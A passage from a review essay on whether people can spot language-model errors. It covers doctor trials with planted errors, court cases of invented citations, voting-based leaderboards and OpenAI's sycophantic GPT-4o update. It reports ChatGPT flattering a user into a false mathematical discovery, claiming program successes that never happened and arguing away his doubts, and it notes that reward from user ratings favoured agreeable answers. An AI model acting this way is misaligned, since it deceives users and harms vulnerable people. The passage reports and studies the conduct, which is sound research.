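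The problem more likely lay in the second stage. Stringham and colleagues had another model rate how closely the software's descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (a perfect match). Mozannar's method scored 3.25 at best, and 2.40 on GPT-3.5's mathematics errors in his own collection. Giving GPT-4o a list of the wrong answers and asking what they had in common scored 4.47 on those same errors. Mozannar's participants may therefore have studied vague or misleading descriptions.

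Stringham and colleagues also object to how he measured success. Someone may correctly distrust the model on a statistics question but still answer it wrong because they don't know statistics. Steyvers's participants had the same problem when they doubted one option and had to guess among the others. Stringham and colleagues therefore asked people only whether they would use the model for a question, which is close to Bansal's idea of failure knowledge as a label on each possible input.

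Twenty people answered this for 20 questions, studied Mozannar's descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses, then answered again for the same questions. Eighteen improved, and the average gain was large compared with the differences between people. Those without graduate training in computer science gained 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for those who had it.

The effect varied widely by subject. Correct predictions rose from 13% to 87% for questions on global facts and from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics. But they fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning, even though the participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends. Stringham and colleagues think that participants matched these questions to descriptions that did not clearly apply to them. Knowledge of a model's failures can therefore mislead people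 who misjudge which kind of question they are reading.

This experiment aimed at discrimination more directly than the others, and its participants did get better at predicting where the model would fail. But it had no untaught group, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the same questions twice. Scores could also have risen because participants became more or less willing to use the model in general, if that change happened to suit the mix of questions. The researchers recruited people they knew because, in a pilot with strangers recruited online, most participants gave nonsensical reasons or misunderstood the task. People who know the researchers may be unusually willing to study a list of a model's weaknesses.

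The participants also made their decisions before seeing any answer. Their lesson would help someone decide whether to ask GPT-3.5 about moral scenarios, but not find a mistake in a particular reply. The descriptions applied to GPT-3.5, so users of a newer model would need new ones.

### Deciding what to ask

People can avoid harm by choosing which questions to ask a chatbot, even if they never get better at spotting its errors. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of teaching this to about 600 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had not been to university. One group watched a short animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, another saw images with a similar purpose, and a control group saw neither. All three groups then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT for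 help in various situations.

For riskier situations, the average was 2.42 out of 5 after the animation and 2.69 after the images, compared with 3.12 in the control group. Ayre and colleagues found no effect for less risky situations. People therefore became more cautious only where a mistake would do more harm, which is much better than doubting everything. But sorting questions by risk doesn't show which answers are wrong, because a chatbot may answer a risky question correctly and a harmless one wrongly. Participants also reported only what they intended to do.

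Lessons on how to word a question may help less than hoped, because users' own poor reasoning can make the AI's answer worse before they have a chance to judge it. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people ranked options in survival problems, first alone and then with an AI assistant. They did this before and after a lesson on prompting, which for some of them focused on sycophancy. When people's own rankings were worse, the assistant's advice was worse too, apparently because it built on their reasoning and did not supply better options they had missed.

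Prompting skills and AI literacy may not be enough to get independent advice, though this conclusion is preliminary. Everyone in the experiment received some kind of lesson, so it can't show how untrained people would have changed with practice. But it suggests that if the assistant has repeated a user's mistake, reading its answer more carefully may not reveal what is missing, and the user would need a source that has not seen their first attempt.

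## Trials with doctors: subject knowledge and AI training

Most people in the teaching experiments knew little about the subject of the answers they judged. Doctors who judge medical advice have studied medicine for years, and some have also taken courses on AI. Trials with doctors can therefore help show how much subject knowledge protects people from a model's errors and whether AI training adds to that protection.

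### Knowing the field

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiology residents, doctors training as specialists, on 15 invented cases of possible breast cancer. Each case included a written report of the scan findings and an AI estimate of the cancer risk, which fitted the findings in some cases and was badly wrong in others. The residents chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or a routine check in a year.

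| | Right choice when the estimate was right | Right choice when the estimate was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, could also tell good estimates from bad ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence in the estimate was 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong. For early-stage residents, the medians were 4 and 3. Subject knowledge is the obvious explanation, although each group had only ten people and the groups may have differed in other ways. The errors were also fairly easy for an expert to spot, because the wrong estimates were 33 to 80 percentage points away from the right ones and the report listed the findings that contradicted them.

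Experienced doctors did much worse in an earlier experiment that required them to interpret the images themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system (not a language model). The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. With wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The two groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so accuracy with right suggestions was a poor guide to who would resist wrong ones.

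Specialists also seem to judge a chatbot's answers more strictly than other doctors do. Çağlar, Özdemir Kaçer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the reliability and risks of ChatGPT-4o*, asked 32 paediatricians and 32 specialists in children's lungs to rate ChatGPT's answers to ten common questions about coughs. Across the ten answers, the lung specialists said something was wrong 31% of the time, compared with 11% for the paediatricians. The specialists were stricter about some answers than others. Both groups gave the answer about antibiotics a median of 8 out of 10 for trustworthiness, but for the answer about how to stop a child coughing at night, the medians were 5 for the paediatricians and 2.5 for the specialists.

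The study had no independent standard for what counted as wrong, and the specialists' verdicts were not always consistent. They rated the night-cough answer the most dangerous, at 8 out of 10, but only 8 of the 32 said anything was wrong with it. Eleven found something wrong with an answer rated 3 for danger.

Patients may be even less critical than doctors. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, doctors rated other doctors' answers about bowel disease as more accurate than ChatGPT's, while patients slightly favoured ChatGPT's. In *Exploring ChatGPT effectiveness in addressing direct patient queries on colorectal cancer screening*, experts rated accuracy lower in one scenario than in others, but ten laypeople found every answer trustworthy.

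Even specialists can miss faults in an answer until they have another to compare it with. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes an experiment in which surgeons rated language models' answers to 15 complex heart-surgery cases, then saw experts' reference answers and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.57% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% in the other direction. Some changes may reflect deference to the experts, but the imbalance suggests that the surgeons had at first accepted some plausible but faulty reasoning.

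### Twenty hours of AI training

In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and his colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) tested whether doctors with AI training would still follow a chatbot's mistakes. *NEJM AI* published the trial in 2026 as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically.

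Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. They could use conventional medical sources and, if they chose, read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left these recommendations unchanged for half of the doctors and planted clinically significant errors in those for three of the six patients for the other half. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

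| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Accuracy of the leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The diagnostic accuracy score also covers the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the next steps. The confidence interval for the difference in this score is 8.3 to 19.7 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

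The averages also understate the harm from the errors, because they include the three cases with good advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three cases, the doctors who received flawed advice scored about 62% for the leading diagnosis in the cases with errors. The doctors probably knew enough to do better. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the trial's registration, describes the errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors.

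The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not remove automation bias. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained doctors might have lost twice as much accuracy, or no more than these doctors did. To measure the training's effect, researchers would have to give both flawed and error-free advice to trained and untrained doctors. They would also have to teach the parts of the course separately to find out whether explaining how language models work helps more than practice in checking their output.

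The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice. Wrong advice on a particular case does seem to be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced diagnostic accuracy significantly below its usual level.

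Comparing different trials doesn't make up for the lack of an untrained group. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial by Qazi's team, 58 trained doctors scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% with conventional sources alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) had found hardly any gain among 50 American doctors. They scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

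*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that AI-literacy training may increase the benefit of using a model, and this contrast seems to fit that. But the doctors in Pakistan also used the newer GPT-4o and had much more room to improve, because they scored about 31 points lower without a model.

A shorter lesson for medical students left the same uncertainty. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a patient before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and worsened for 26. Both groups felt more influenced by AI than the students whose accuracy stayed the same. They seem to have noticed that the chatbot had changed their minds, but not whether their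 answers had improved.

### A warning about a particular case

If trained doctors still follow bad advice, it may help to tell them which advice looks doubtful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors with AI training diagnosed six patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers again planted errors in three of them. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations, while the others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each recommendation, a coloured light and a number showing how likely it was to be right.

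According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light is red if their average rating is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it is 100%, and orange otherwise.

Doctors who saw the two cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The light is probably the main reason, because the other cue, ChatGPT's overall accuracy on standard tests, is the same for every patient. That figure may help doctors decide how much to trust ChatGPT in general, but they can't use it to tell which three recommendations contain errors. It could also have misled them, because the researchers had made half of the recommendations wrong. Unless ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests was also close to 50%,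 the figure overstated how good the advice was.

A signal that changes from case to case can help doctors tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Suppose that 80 of 100 recommendations are right, and a red light appears on 14 of the 20 wrong ones and 8 of the 80 right ones. A recommendation with a red light then has a 64% chance of being wrong, compared with about 8% for the others. Even without knowing how any of the models work, a doctor with time to rework 22 cases would find 14 errors by choosing the red ones, but only four or five by choosing at random.

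Doctors may also be able to do more with such a warning than other people. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, wording that matched a model's confidence helped ordinary users recognise doubtful answers but not find better ones. A doctor who sees a red light can go back to the symptoms and test results and make a different diagnosis.

The trial does not show how well the light would work in a hospital. The researchers tested the two cues together, so they can't tell how much each contributed. According to Syfrah (2026), which republishes the registration, doctors earn 18 points for the most accurate leading diagnosis and one point for each correct supporting or opposing finding. A higher average score could therefore mean that they rejected more errors, accepted more good advice or gave better reasons.

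Planted errors may also be easier for the three models to detect than real ones. GPT-5.1 was both the adviser and one of the raters, but the researchers had planted the mistakes it was rating. If it makes a mistake of its own, it may well be confident in it, and the other two models may share it. The light would then stay orange or turn green for a wrong diagnosis. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need to collect errors that ChatGPT makes on its own.

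### Citations that support a wrong answer

Citations are another signal that can help people judge individual answers, and doctors should be better than most people at assessing them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied 46 doctors from 21 countries who worked in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that searches medical guidelines and a textbook, along with the passages it had used. The doctors rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

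The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they reconsidered their answers with CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so part of the improvement may have come from thinking about the questions a second time.

Chanda and colleagues calculated Schemmer's two reliance rates and split the cases by whether the doctor thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

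| | A passage seemed to support the answer | No passage seemed to support it | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 110 of 171 (64.3%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |
| Rate of adopting good advice ÷ rate of giving up a right answer for bad advice | 1.18 | 4.25 | 1.82 |

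The doctors gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a passage seemed to support CORA's wrong one. The last row, calculated from the two above it, shows how closely their decisions depended on whether CORA was right. They were much better at telling good advice from bad when no passage seemed to support it, but in those cases they also rejected 33 of CORA's 50 right answers.

Apparent support from a passage was a useful sign that CORA was right. In the table, CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements (84%) in which a passage seemed to support its answer, and in 50 of the 75 (67%) without apparent support. Following this sign corrected 93 of the doctors' answers and made 15 correct ones wrong. But doctors could not rely on it when a passage about the right disease or drug seemed to justify the wrong answer.

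Chanda and colleagues did not vary the quality of the citations, so they can't say the passages caused the doctors to change their minds. A doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more likely to think a passage supported it. The researchers told participants to judge the passages separately from the answer, but that may be hard to do. The percentages for wrong advice are also uncertain because they come from only 48 decisions. The confidence interval for the 34.8% runs from 17.2% to 52.6%.

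In Kim's experiment, most people never opened a link, which suggested that citations would protect them better if they read the sources. These doctors had to rate every passage before continuing, and CORA's software highlighted the relevant sentences. They still abandoned most of their right answers when a passage seemed to support a wrong one. An accurate passage may not settle the question, so readers need to check whether it rules out the other answers as well as whether it fits the one they were shown.

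### Weighing the average gain against the harm

Doctors who use language models usually do better on average than doctors who don't. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports this for several kinds of diagnostic task, but warns that the size of the benefit varies and that journals may have published favourable results more readily.

The results from Chanda and colleagues give a rough estimate of when such a gain outweighs the harm from bad advice. The doctors' accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points when CORA was right and fell by about 18 when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same size, CORA would improve the doctors' average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 53% of the time. The study's counts imply it was right in 87.5% of the decisions.

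This calculation treats every mistake as equally serious. The doctors corrected nearly five answers for each one they changed from right to wrong, so the gain would disappear if a new error did almost five times as much harm as a correction did good. That could happen, without showing up in average accuracy, if a system helped with many minor rashes but sometimes led a doctor to dismiss a melanoma.

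Doctors also lose accuracy when they reject good advice. If they had accepted all of CORA's answers, they would have scored 87.5%, about five points more than they did. They started with a wrong answer and did not adopt CORA's right one 61 times, and they gave up a right answer for its wrong one 17 times. Medical Economics reports that people often override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and that highly trained experts have the strongest tendency to do so. Subject knowledge may therefore make doctors better at catching errors but also more willing to reject advice that is better than their own judgement.

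Doctors can also leave good advice from a model out of their plans. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026), in *First, do NOHARM*, asked 101 American doctors to write treatment plans for patients whose cases generalists had sent to specialists for advice. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but the doctors often omitted the model's useful suggestions, and they scored lower than many AI systems working alone. They exchanged messages with the model fewer than twice per case on average.

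The AI systems also left things out. When Wu and colleagues tested 24 of them on the same kind of case, omissions made up more than 80% of the errors that could cause severe harm. This figure may be too high, because the automatic grader often counted a step as missing if the answer only implied it. Omissions are especially hard to catch by reading an answer carefully, because every sentence in it can be true. To notice one, a doctor has to know what a complete answer would contain, and neither a general warning about hallucinations nor an outline of next-token prediction provides that knowledge.

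Doctors can notice things that a model misses. In the earlier trial by Qazi's team, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than doctors who used it, but the doctors did better in 31% of cases. Qazi said in a statement from LUMS that these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the model seemed to have missed. Wu and colleagues calculated that doctors who had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans would have outscored both the model and their actual plans. Adding every suggestion would have helped because most of the serious errors were omissions. It would be dangerous for the doctors in Qazi's later trials, where half of the flawed group's recommendations contained a planted error.

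## Court filings, false discoveries and user votes: records from real use

In the trials with doctors, researchers knew how many errors there were because they had planted them. Outside the laboratory, we know about a wrong answer only if somebody noticed it and wrote it down. Courts have recorded cases that lawyers cited but that do not exist, and journalists have reported on people whom a chatbot persuaded that they had made a great discovery. Chatbot companies also keep their users' votes and ratings. These records show what people do when a wrong answer can cost them money or their reputation, although nobody designed the records to test what people know about language models.

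### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about material that AI made up, usually citations of nonexistent cases. With some exceptions, he includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. By late November 2026 he had identified 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

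The best known case is *Mata v. Avianca* from 2023, Magnus's example of a lawyer who trusted ChatGPT's citations. Willison (2025) recalls thinking at the time that the publicity would "inoculate" other lawyers against the same mistake, but it did not. Vaquill, a legal-data company, counted 4 American entries involving a lawyer for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to 12 October. Lawyers also use AI far more than they did in 2023, so the increase doesn't show that they have become more careless.

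Most of the people who file invented citations are not lawyers. Of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill counted, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. It would be natural to conclude that legal training helps people catch inventions, but the counts can't establish this, because they depend on four things:

recorded cases = filings written with AI × share whose draft contains an invention × share of those that the filer misses × share of those that a court discusses

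Only the third factor measures how well people judge a chatbot's output. Nobody knows the first factor for either group, so lawyers might miss a larger share of fabrications than other people do and still account for fewer cases.

The same formula helps interpret the recent fall in numbers. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the unfinished fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, which would lower the second factor. Cases could fall for this reason even as use grew. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law students with summer jobs at firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But filers may also have started checking more, or judges may have stopped remarking on a familiar problem. Part of the fall is probably due to a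 delay in counting. Charlotin's total grew by 150 between 10 October and late November, more than the 117 cases he had logged for the fourth quarter, so he was apparently still adding older decisions.

Charlotin himself does not think there are that many cases, all things considered.

### How a trained lawyer filed invented law

*Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery over the advance payment of legal fees, is unusually well documented. The judge set out most of the sequence of events in a July 2026 order (Will, 2026).

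| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 January | The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a brief |
| 27 January | The defendants' lawyers pointed out invented citations, quotations and legal claims in it |
| 28 January | The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using an AI tool to revise the text without verifying the citations, blamed an oversight in a paralegal's review, and filed a corrected brief |
| 29 January | He insisted that the cited cases were real and supported his arguments, and complained that his opponents should have raised the errors with him first |
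| 2 February | The judge decided the dispute in the plaintiffs' favour but kept the matter of the errors open |
| 1 July | She ordered the lawyer and his firm to show why she should not punish them |
| November | She ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 |

In the correction on 28 January, the lawyer removed the quotation marks around false statements of law but left the statements in place. For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that people with a duty to act for a company almost always have financial interests aligned with the company's. *Perconti* is a real decision about the use of company money for personal benefit, but Will found no such principle in it.

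According to Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, this lawyer chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI, led internal training and had taken several courses on AI ethics. He was testing Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, and used it to help draft and shorten arguments. He asked a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check the citations, then filed the brief without checking their work or looking up the cases himself. The firm had a written policy that required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training, so the court did not punish the firm. It also declined to order the lawyer to take another course, because he had already taken so many.

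He had subject knowledge, training in the risks of AI and access to every case he cited. There is no record of whether he could have explained next-token prediction, but it is hard to see how that would have helped, since he already had reason to check and had even arranged for somebody to do it.

His case also suggests that checking a citation involves two tasks. Anyone can find out in seconds whether a cited case exists, and the Free Law Project, where Hicks works, offers free tools for comparing AI's legal work with court records. Finding out whether the case supports the claim requires reading it. A lawyer in a hurry may do only the first task and feel that both are done. Vaquill describes a similar partial correction in Oregon, where lawyers deleted invented cases but kept the statements of law that rested on them, and the judge called it a cover-up.

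Having more lawyers sign a filing does not necessarily mean that more of them check it. In February 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that five lawyers in one lawsuit had signed filings that cited fabricated or misrepresented legal authorities. Each may have assumed that another had read the cases, although their roles differed and the court punished them accordingly.

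Output from specialised tools also needs checking. The court record names the tool in only 117 of the 587 American entries that involve lawyers, and in about 30 to 40 of those it was a product sold to lawyers, by Vaquill's count. Some people may rely on AI output without setting out to use a chatbot. In England, a senior prosecutor cited a non-existent case to the High Court, and the reference reportedly came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search, according to a Guardian story quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

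The people in Charlotin's database all failed to check, because courts have no reason to write about those who did. A lawyer who looks up every cited case and deletes the invented ones before filing does not appear in it.

### Three weeks with a false discovery

A lawyer can look up a case, but someone who believes a chatbot has helped them make a scientific discovery may have no comparable way to check their claim.

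Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto who had not finished high school, spent about 300 hours over three weeks in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT. He came to believe that he had invented a new kind of mathematics. He later gave the whole conversation, more than 3,000 pages, to the New York Times. DT Next republished the newspaper's article as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) adds details.

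It began on 6 May, after Brooks watched a video about pi with his son. He asked ChatGPT to explain pi, then remarked that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Brooks suggested that numbers might change over time, and ChatGPT helped him turn the idea into a theory, which it named chronoarithmics. Within two days, it told him the theory was worth patenting.

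Brooks wanted proof, so ChatGPT wrote programs to test the theory on problems such as breaking encryption. When the real programs made little progress, ChatGPT reported successes that had not happened. Brooks couldn't read the code. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the material for the New York Times, saw a warning sign in how ChatGPT mixed the technical meanings of words with their looser ones. He also thought the long, structured replies made the work look rigorous.

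Brooks was convinced that he had found a threat to the world's computer security, and he wrote to government agencies and dozens of researchers. Hardly anyone answered, and ChatGPT told him this was because his findings were so serious. When his brother told him to snap out of it, ChatGPT explained why his brother was wrong. ChatGPT thus gave Brooks a reason to dismiss each piece of evidence against his theory.

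He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and on 13 May he asked whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop that existed only within their conversation. This was a very good guess about what was happening, but ChatGPT's reply denied it.

Brooks also consulted Google's chatbot Gemini. According to Milton, he first described the theory in a leading way, and Gemini replied that if it were viable he would be a modern-day Einstein. The same could be said of almost any theory that would break modern encryption, so the reply was not evidence that this one would, but Brooks still found it encouraging. On 24 May he opened a new chat with Gemini, described his work as a hypothetical case, and this time asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks, who is now suing OpenAI, carried messages between the two chatbots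 for about half an hour until ChatGPT admitted that the results were false.

Gemini did better because it was asked in a new chat, without the earlier conversation. When the New York Times gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the middle of that conversation, both continued much as ChatGPT had. One reason is that the earlier conversation is part of the model's input, and after a hundred pages about a historic breakthrough, the most likely continuation is more of the same. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, compares chatbots to improvising actors who build on the scene so far. A user who understood this would have a reason to distrust the fiftieth reassurance and start a new chat, but a user who had only heard the advice "ask again in a new chat" could have done the same.

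ChatGPT would probably have approved of Brooks's work whether he was right or wrong, which made it what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector. Asking it 50 times added almost no evidence that he was right, because the earlier approvals were part of the input for the later ones.

We can't tell from one man's story how often this happens, or to whom. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat saw signs of a manic episode, but Brooks's own therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Brooks had used ChatGPT for years for recipes, advice and work, and said he "always felt like it was right". Its good answers to ordinary questions had raised his trust in its answers about mathematics, which he could not judge.

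### Tests for a discovery made with a chatbot

A poster called eggsyntax wrote a guide for people in this position on the forum LessWrong, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (2025). The warning signs it lists include approval from a chatbot in a conversation of more than eight turns, no earlier publications in the field, new terminology, and experts who don't reply. Brooks's case fits nearly all of them. The guide then proposes three tests, in order of effort:

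1. Give a written account of the idea to a leading model that has not seen it before, with memory and personalisation switched off. Ask for a critical analysis without revealing whose work it is, and decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer.
2. State a specific, quantitative hypothesis, register in advance what it predicts, and run an experiment that would expose it if it were false.
3. Write the shortest and clearest version possible, link to the results of the first two tests, and politely ask other people for feedback.

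Anyone can do the first test in a few minutes, without knowing the subject or how language models work. Brooks eventually did something similar, but he took the criticism back to ChatGPT, which eggsyntax warns against because a chatbot that has misled someone once may well do so again. Brooks was lucky that ChatGPT accepted the criticism.

A person can rely more on a fresh model's rejection of a theory like Brooks's than on its approval. Suppose that such a theory has a 1% chance of being correct, and that a fresh model approves 90 of 100 correct theories and 10 of 100 false ones. A rejection lowers the chance to about 0.1%, which should be enough for most people to dismiss the theory. An approval raises it to only about 8%, so the theory is still probably false. These error rates are invented, and eggsyntax gives no measured ones, but the second test is necessary unless fresh models are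 far more accurate than this.

The second test drew the most criticism. One commenter objected, fairly, that much of science involves no hypothesis or experiment, and thought it would be better to require people to know the state of the art in the field they claim to have advanced. The reply was that if the guide allowed exceptions, the readers who most needed the test would assume they were exceptions. For pure mathematics, where experiments don't apply, eggsyntax says only that people need feedback from a different source.

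Some of the discoveries amateurs claim to have made with chatbots are now real. In 2026 Nature reported that Liam Price, who had no formal training in mathematics and had not yet been to university, used ChatGPT to solve a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Like Brooks, Price was an amateur who used a chatbot and made a large claim, but specialists could check the proof. As AI improves, the 1% in the example above may become too low, and rejecting a result because an amateur produced it with a chatbot will be wrong more often.

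### What votes reward

Single cases reveal little about users in general, but companies also collect people's judgements in very large numbers. Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, runs the best-known leaderboard based on votes. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) describes how it works. A user types any prompt and sees answers from two randomly chosen, unnamed models side by side. The user may then vote for one, call it a tie or mark both as bad, and learns the models' names only after voting. Arena combines the votes into a public ranking.

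A vote records which answer someone preferred. People often ask about things they don't know, so many voters can't tell which answer is correct and may judge the answers by how they look. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), for example, judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

Users' votes are linked to the style of an answer. *RSI Arena* (2026), a smaller project with its own voters, found that the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. Lists and bold text were even more strongly associated with winning than length was, while headings made no difference. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government. After controlling for other features of style, it found that bold text and a varied vocabulary had the most stable links with winning.

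In 2024 Arena's researchers began to correct for this, after users wondered why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. The usual ranking model gives each chatbot a strength and treats the chance of winning as a function of the difference between two strengths. The correction adds a term for style:

chance that A beats B = σ(strength of A − strength of B + weight × (style of A − style of B))

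Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and style stands for measurements such as length and the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. The votes determine the weight. If long answers tend to win whichever model writes them, the style term accounts for that advantage instead of the model's strength. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang found in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that the correction changed the ranking. In *RSI Arena*, it narrowed the gap between the best and worst of ten models from 365 points to 208. If those points follow the usual scale, on which a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1, the best model would beat the worst 89% of the time before the correction and 77% after it.

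Correcting the ranking for length may also remove differences in substance, since a longer answer may contain more. If one reply to a medical question lists four danger signs and another lists two, the correction discounts part of the first reply's real advantage. *What Wins a Vote?* makes this objection to the original correction, which could not determine whether style was a bias or a sign of quality. Arena acknowledges the same problem in a later correction for emoji and cheerful tone, since positive answers may also be better ones.

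Votes also contain some information about ability. Across the ten models in *RSI Arena*, the correlation between people's ratings and progress on standard tests was 0.73 without the correction and 0.72 with it. With only ten models, the true figure could be much higher or lower. Still, people who prefer bold text and long answers may also, on average, prefer the more capable model. Their votes would then be useful for choosing a chatbot, even if none of them were good at spotting a particular false answer.

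### The flattering GPT-4o

User ratings can also change the model itself. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what went wrong with its spring 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Among other changes, the company had added a reinforcement learning reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' approval sometimes favoured more agreeable answers.

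Before the launch, the new version did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers, experienced model designers who spend time talking to each new version, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI decided to trust the users and the tests, although none of the automatic tests measured sycophancy.

OpenAI began releasing the new version of GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users complained, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term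 feedback", and it later called the launch "the wrong call".

The user trial was unlikely to expose this fault, because its participants were much like the people whose approval had helped shape the model. Both groups would tend to overlook the same problems, much as Goldman's guru and his followers do.

The experts did only slightly better. According to OpenAI, sycophancy did not come up explicitly in their testing, because some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. They had a vague suspicion, and the company set it aside, as the participants in *Is That Clear?* usually did with theirs. These testers knew far more than ordinary users about how the model worked, but they also knew how OpenAI wanted it to behave and had talked to many earlier versions, so it is unclear which kind of knowledge made them uneasy. OpenAI also does not say how often testers have felt uneasy about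 a version that turned out to be fine.

Ordinary users also noticed the flattery, and within days they were complaining about it. A single reply that praises a plan may just seem kind, but the pattern is easier to notice after a week of such replies, or in a screenshot of a chatbot praising someone else's terrible idea. Ratings of individual answers can't capture that pattern. Sycophancy continued after OpenAI withdrew the update. Brooks asked his question about pi eight days after the company began to restore the older version.

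### An error that someone caught

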